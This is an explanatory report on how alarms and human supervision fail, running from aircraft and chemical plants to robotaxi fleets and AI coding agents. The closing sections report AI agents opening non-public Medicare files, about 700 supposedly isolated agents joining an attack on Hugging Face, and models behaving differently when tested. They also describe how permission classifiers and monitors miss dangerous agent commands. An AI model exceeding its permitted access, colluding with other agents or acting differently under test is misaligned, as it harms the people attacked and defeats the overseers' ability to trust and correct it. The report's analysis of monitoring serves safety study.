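The right action was physically simple, since pilots could stop MCAS with two switches. The crew who flew the Lion Air aeroplane the day before its crash did so, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Their success does not justify assuming that almost every crew would solve the problem in seconds.

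The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for a new assessment of the MAX that considered all the alerts a failure could produce, and the same for other airliners whose safety depends on a quick response. It also called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and standards for diagnostic tools that would help crews identify a failure and decide what to deal with first.

In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesigned 737 MAX. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The "AOA DISAGREE" message now works on every MAX. These changes mainly remove the need for pilots to diagnose a failure quickly, which is more dependable than trying to help them diagnose it faster.

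### A stall warning that stopped too soon: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aeroplane stalled. The stall alarm, a voice repeating "stall" and a chirping sound, continued for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse.

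The 2012 report by the BEA, the French investigators, explained why the stall warning had stopped. The vanes that measure the wings' angle to the airflow need a steady flow of air. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers therefore treated the angle as invalid, partly to prevent false alarms, and gave no stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. To the pilots, it could have seemed that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

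The crew never mentioned the warning and never recovered. The aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The warning's stopping and restarting can't fully explain this, because the crew had not responded properly to its first 54 seconds either. Like the pilots in the windshear experiment, they may have been too busy to take in a sound they could plainly hear. The BEA also pointed to their lack of training in stalls at high altitude.

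The stall warning on Air France 447 allowed for only two states, stalled and not stalled, and treated missing data as not stalled. The US rule requires an alert to disappear when the condition ends. While the FAA was drafting the rule, Airbus asked for exceptions when the data needed to judge the condition are unavailable, and suggested that the system should confirm that the condition has ended. The FAA kept its wording, but advised that if an alert persists because the data have been lost, the pilot should usually assume that the condition still exists. This advice is sound for an alert that stays on, but it would not have helped the Air France 447 crew because their warning stopped.

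A safer design would keep the stall warning on when the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots and the data become invalid, unless other sensors show that the aeroplane has recovered or is on the ground. The system would need a reliable ground sensor, because a parked aeroplane also has an airspeed below 60 knots and would otherwise set off constant false warnings at the gate. The BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds.

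### Nuisance alerts and the state of the rules in 2026

The US rule requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. EASA and Cessna objected that no designer could prevent them all. The FAA replied that it wanted prevention to be part of the design process and would expect manufacturers to do better as technology improved.

EASA's guidance includes inhibits, which block an alert during a phase of flight when it would distract the crew or serve no purpose. If the pilots set an inhibit themselves, the cockpit must show it for as long as it lasts. Pilots must also be able to silence most warnings after acknowledging them, and to bring back a message they have cleared if the condition persists.

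EASA's guidance also rules out pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence a false alert. Yet when EASA cleared the redesigned MAX to fly in January 2021, it allowed crews to pull a breaker to stop a false stick shaker, because the aeroplane had no switch to silence it. The exception was reasonable, since a column that shakes for a whole flight is a serious distraction, but it shows how far the MAX was from the current standard.

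The US rule took effect in January 2011 for new designs and certain modifications. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from parts of the rule, arguing that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. The American and European texts are harmonised, but EASA reports significant differences in how authorities interpret them.

After the MAX crashes, Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help pilots to prioritise them. It then exempted two late versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on condition that the whole family get an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAXs must have both from one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and existing ones within three years.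 At the start of 2026 Boeing still expected certification that year, so the deadlines fall no earlier than 2027 and 2029.

### Fitting the response into the time available

However clear an alarm is, the operator can prevent harm only if

monitor delay + noticing + diagnosis + action < time until harm

The crew of Helios 522 had several minutes to put on their oxygen masks, which would have taken seconds, but they spent all of that time on the wrong diagnosis. Designers often compare the available time with a typical response time, without accounting for how much response times vary between people.

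The tank's high-level alarm is now set at 80 percent. After the inlet valve sticks open, the water takes 10 minutes to rise from that level to the rim. The filter delays the alarm by 1 minute, and closing the hand valve takes 4. That leaves 5 minutes for the operator to notice the alarm and diagnose the fault. If the operator typically needs 2, there seem to be 3 minutes to spare.

But some responses take much longer than the typical one. The Electric Power Research Institute, which studied crews in nuclear plant simulators, describes the variation with a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses:

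chance of being late = 1 − Φ(ln(*W* ÷ *m*) ÷ σ)

Here *W* is the time left for noticing and diagnosis, *m* is the median time people need, σ measures how much they vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution found in statistical tables. A σ of 0.7 is within the range seen in the simulators. For the tank,

1 − Φ(ln(5 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9.5 percent

The operator would be too late about one time in ten, despite having more than twice the typical time needed. Moving the alarm to 70 percent would add 5 minutes, while other work might double the time the operator needs:

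| Alarm setting | Operator free (median 2 minutes) | Operator busy (median 4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 9.5% late | 37% late |
| 70 percent | 1.1% late | 9.5% late |

The earlier alarm looks much better, but it is set only 10 points above the normal level, so slosh would set it off more often. If these false alarms slowed the operator's response, some of the gain would disappear.

### Why analysts assume one failure in ten

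Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often a fault will get past all their safeguards and cause an accident. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. If the tank's inlet valve sticks open once in ten years and the operator's response to the alarm fails one time in ten, the tank overflows once in 100 years. Adding the separate automatic cut-off from the earlier calculation, which fails about once in 285 demands, reduces that to about once in 28,500 years.

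Analysts commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. A 2001 guide from the AIChE's process safety centre uses that figure for a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal and at least 10 minutes to respond. Part of the reason is that most alarms run on the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, analysts cannot claim more than a tenfold risk reduction from such a system unless it meets the requirements for safety equipment. EEMUA's alarm guide likewise calls for a separate, safety-grade alarm system to support any claimed failure rate below one in ten, and advises against ever claiming a rate below one in 100 for an operator.

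People account for most of the risk, however. Suppose the tank's alarm hardware fails on 0.35 percent of demands, the operator responds too late on 9.5 percent, and in 1 percent of the remaining cases turns the wrong valve. The combined chance of failure is

1 − 0.9965 × 0.905 × 0.99 ≈ 10.7 percent

A perfect sensor would reduce this only to 10.4 percent.

The one-in-ten figure does not apply if the alarm shares a sensor with the control that failed. exida's *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015) describes the overflow at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot, where a tank's level gauge failed and disabled the high-level alarm that relied on it. A separate switch should have raised a second alarm and shut off the flow, but it failed too, so the operators received no alarm. At BP's Texas City refinery, where explosions killed 15 people, a false reading showed the level in a tower falling while the tower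 was overfilling, and the backup high-level alarm did not sound.

An operator failure rate of one in ten when the alarm does sound is roughly consistent with estimates from nuclear power, although many of those rest on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes one time in ten, within 20 minutes one time in 100, and within 30 minutes one time in 1,000.

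The same handbook gives a much lower failure rate, one in 10,000, for just starting to respond to an alarm that sounds alone. The average rate for each alarm rises to one in 20 when ten sound at once, and to one in four when more than 40 do. A failure rate of one in ten is therefore too optimistic for an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven.

Simulator tests support that conclusion. In an international study at Norway's Halden reactor project, 14 nuclear crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. One crew exceeded the time limit when the usual indications were present. Seven exceeded a slightly longer limit when another fault hid some of those indications. Fourteen crews are too few to give a precise rate, but the increase from one failure to seven suggests that clear indications matter more than the choice of a standard figure. The 1968 autopilot experiment also supports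 this, since pilots missed about 3 percent of passive failures with the panel and 22 percent with the caution light.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same operator twice. If the tank had two alarms, each with a one-in-ten chance of failure, multiplying would suggest that both fail only once in 100 demands. But an operator who misunderstood the first alarm will probably misunderstand the second. Swain and Guttmann's formula for closely linked tasks puts the chance of a second failure after a first at

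(1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 55 percent

Both responses would then fail about once in 18 demands, so the second alarm would not even halve the risk.

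## Supervising many autonomous machines and software agents

The one-in-ten estimate assumes an operator running one plant. A robotaxi company's remote staff may share thousands of vehicles, and a programmer may have several software agents working at once. Nobody can watch that many machines, so an operator usually looks at a machine only when it sends a request for help. A machine that fails without detecting the failure sends no request, and the operator is probably looking at something else.

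A remote operator also can't hear or feel the machine. On 25 April 2006, the pilot of a Predator B drone patrolling the Arizona border had trouble with his console and switched control to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. A pilot on board would have heard the engine stop, but the remote pilot saw only that the drone was losing height and didn't know why. It crashed near Nogales. In 2007 the NTSB recommended better visual and aural indications of critical faults, such as a stopped engine, at the control station.

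Ships raise the same problem. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships, planned for one person on shore to monitor six ships. In 2014, Man, Lundh and Porathe, who worked on the project, discussed the loss of "ship sense", a seafarer's feel for how a vessel is moving. An operator on shore who had the Royal Majesty's GPS track, but not its officers' windows and lookouts, would have seen a ship exactly on course.

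The link to the machine can fail too. If the video freezes or lags, the operator gets a misleading indication, a view of the road that looks real but is out of date. An alarm for late images would make this an annunciated failure. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, drew on letters to seven US companies and found average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. The senator's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that this much delay can make remote driving dangerous.

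At most of these companies, though, remote staff only answer questions or give guidance, while the car does the steering and braking. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. A delay of a third of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice, and waiting for a staff member to become free usually takes longer.

### How many machines one person can supervise

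Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run unattended. If the interaction time is the attention it needs at each intervention, then

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to before the first one needs help again, and the 1 counts that first robot. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) uses a similar equation based on how long a robot stays active.

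Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which needs help once every five hours (300 minutes), and each request takes two minutes. The fan-out is 300 ÷ 2 + 1 = 151, so about seven operators could run the whole fleet. They would be busy 95 percent of the time, and requests would often queue because they arrive at random. Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives an average wait of about five minutes with seven operators and six seconds with ten. The formula assumes requests are independent and vary in length.

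The estimate does not hold when the requests have a common cause. If all 1,000 vehicles need help within the same ten minutes, they create 33 operator-hours of work, which seven operators would take almost five hours to clear. Adding three more operators, which nearly eliminated the ordinary queue, would cut that only to three hours and 20 minutes.

Fan-out also assumes that operators know which machine needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a simulation of one person supervising several drones, and the number the person could manage fell by up to 67 percent. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation and not realising that a drone needed attention. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36 percent.

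Alarms can recover some of this loss. In 2005 Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the drones' systems. Automatic sound alerts improved the monitoring and the flying. An autopilot also helped with the target search by taking over part of the work.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

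Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all involved dark traffic lights. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) later described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

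*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also describes a stopped Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new trips doesn't clear the requests already in the queue. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had also delayed its answers to hotline calls, so the overload that caused the street blockages made them harder to report.

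The fleet example can be checked roughly against these figures. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February, or one for every 43. If staffing was similar in December, the 70 agents would have needed about 24 minutes to answer simultaneous two-minute requests from all 829 vehicles. The real disruption lasted much longer. A vehicle that got past one dark light soon came to another, and the agents also had other cities to look after.

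Nobody outside Waymo can make a better estimate, because the company has not published the number of requests or the response times. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, which is the main figure needed to calculate fan-out. The average Waymo ride can take at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time, since seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week and the company provides more than 400,000 rides a week.

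Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The individual vehicles annunciated their difficulty, but Waymo lacked a prompt alarm for the condition they shared. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there send fewer requests.

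In the 1,000-vehicle example, operators would normally receive about 33 requests every ten minutes. A threshold of 60 requests in ten minutes would cause about one false alarm a year if requests were independent, and more in practice because demand changes during the day. In a surge of 1,000 requests, the alarm would sound after about 35 seconds. The company could then tell vehicles to park before they reached a dark junction, which would help much more than calling in a few extra operators.

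The order in which staff answer requests can also matter. Some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is hard if the system handles each vehicle separately.

### A fleet-wide failure and a wrong answer

The common cause in San Francisco was outside the vehicles, but a common cause can also be in the company's own systems. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

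City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a customer service representative who claimed to know nothing about a widespread malfunction and needed a vehicle number to look into the problem. That representative may have been badly informed, but support that handles one vehicle at a time is poorly suited to a fault in shared software or servers, which can stop the whole fleet at once.

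Remote staff can make mistakes even when they answer a single request promptly. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the vehicle passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Other road users made the same mistake, and six vehicles passed the bus in total.

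The companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the vehicle in Austin followed it. The vehicle had requested help because its assessment was uncertain, so that assessment was a weak check on the agent's answer. A safer rule would keep the vehicle stopped unless the agent and the vehicle's sensors both indicated that the bus's signals were off. That would cause more delays behind buses that had finished loading, and more calls to remote staff.

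### Rules for remote operation

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. In April 2026, however, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced state rules that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allow emergency officials to order vehicles out of an area electronically. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies have two minutes after such an order to direct their fleets to leave, and that the rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

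The 30-second limit addresses the hotline problem, but it will achieve little if staff answer a call and then put the dispatcher on hold. It also doesn't cover requests from the vehicles.

A California bill, SB 1246, proposed setting the number of remote staff. One analysis from the California Legislature gives a minimum of one for every three passenger vehicles, and another gives one for every five. In the 1,000-vehicle example, a ratio of one to five means 200 operators, who could clear the surge in ten minutes. On an ordinary day they would be busy about 3 percent of the time, and the experiments on long watches suggest that they might not stay alert. It would probably be better to employ fewer operators and spend the savings on making the vehicles able to park themselves safely, provided they can find somewhere to park without help.

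The IMO announced in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) that it had adopted an international code for autonomous ships in May. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) relied on an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public in mid-June.

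The IMO MASS Code allows a ship's master to work from a remote operations centre and remain responsible for the ship (Neves da Luz, *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*). According to Shipping Telegraph (2026), crew on board or on shore should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. The classification society DNV notes that the code treats the ship, the remote centre, the data link and the people as parts of one system.

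Verifying a decision is the hardest of these duties. If the remote centre receives only the position the autopilot is using, the operator has nothing to compare it with. A regulator assessing a remote centre could ask what independent information the operator receives, such as a second position source or a radar picture, and how many ships the operator has to check.

### Permission prompts for software agents

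A software agent is an AI program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automatic classifier would replace most permission prompts for several groups of customers. It reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the whole plans the agent presented for approval.

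Because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, the 97 percent figure shows how little information a prompt carries, not that users were careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and every command triggers a prompt, the prompt's positive predictive value as a danger alarm is 0.1 percent, far below the tank alarm's 4.7 percent.

An experiment in the same announcement is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. The classifier judged the same commands, with these results:

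| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Putting a person behind the classifier would have added very little. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent. If their misses had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six. The commands that the classifier missed, which most needed a second check, seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

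These are a company's own figures in support of a product change, and paid testers on an artificial project had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. The announcement also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one but be useless. Still, using a single unexpected event in each session is a good design, similar to the driving test in which 28 percent of drivers hit an object they were looking at.

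Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Like the ship crews who bypass alarm circuits, these users stopped the interruptions but also lost the protection.

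Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. A user who reviewed every block would make about 109 decisions instead of 10,000, and about 8 percent of the 109 would concern a real danger. Roughly one dangerous command would run without a prompt. With manual approval, the user would see all ten dangerous commands but, at the testers' rate, would approve eight or nine. The classifier does much better in this example, although its misses are unannunciated.

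Permission prompts also show that fan-out is a flawed measure of good supervision, because it depends on how long the operator spends on each decision but not on whether the decision is right. If an agent runs for five minutes between prompts and the user spends ten seconds on each, the formula gives 31 agents. If the user starts approving prompts in two seconds without reading them, it gives 151.

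### How long two agent incidents went undetected

Prompts and classifiers act before a command runs. If they miss something, somebody has to discover it afterwards, as with any unannunciated failure. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show how long that can take.

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. OpenAI learned of it in August, between one and three months later.

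The other incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

The difference may come from what the agents did. An attack disturbs the victim's systems, which gives the victim a reason to investigate. Opening a file may leave no trace except a log entry, so it resembles a latent failure more than a jammed sensor. Two incidents are too few to establish this. They also can't show how long such events usually stay hidden, because any that are still undiscovered are missing from the sample.

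Searching the logs works like a proof test and, like any proof test, finds only what it covers. If a company searched every three months for agents acting outside their permitted scope, an incident would stay hidden for about six weeks on average. Searching daily would cut that average to half a day.

People can't supervise large numbers of agents just by reading their messages. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of the Hugging Face attack. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 194 hours to look through them. Software therefore has to select what people read, and the problems it misses matter as much as those missed by any other monitor.

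### What carries over from machinery

The arithmetic of queues and hidden failures doesn't depend on the type of machine, so it applies to software agents with little change. The evidence on rare events also seems to carry over. The decline from 17 to 5 percent during a session resembles what happens to people watching dials and gauges, although the announcement doesn't establish whether fatigue or a growing expectation of harmless prompts caused it.

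Practice failures could work better for software agents than for aeroplanes. As in baggage screening, the test can be harmless, because an experimenter can show a dangerous command without running it. Anthropic used this method to measure how well people detect such commands. It remains to be tested whether regular practice would improve detection, and for how long, among people using agents for their own work.

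Past failure rates are a poorer guide to the reliability of software agents than to that of mechanical parts. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will seize from thousands of similar valves, but a new version of an agent may behave differently from the last, and the same agent may be reliable on one task and not on another. Unlike a valve, an AI model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, so a passed test is weaker evidence that it will be reliable in use.

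There is also little evidence on how long people need to diagnose an agent's mistake. No study comparable to the driving and nuclear simulator studies seems to have tested someone who returns to an agent after an hour and has to work out which of its 300 actions went wrong. Without such measurements, a claim that one person can safely supervise 20 agents rests mainly on how rarely the agents interrupt that person.

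The weakest assumption behind fan-out is that the machines are independent, each a separate source of work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 700 of them joined the attack.
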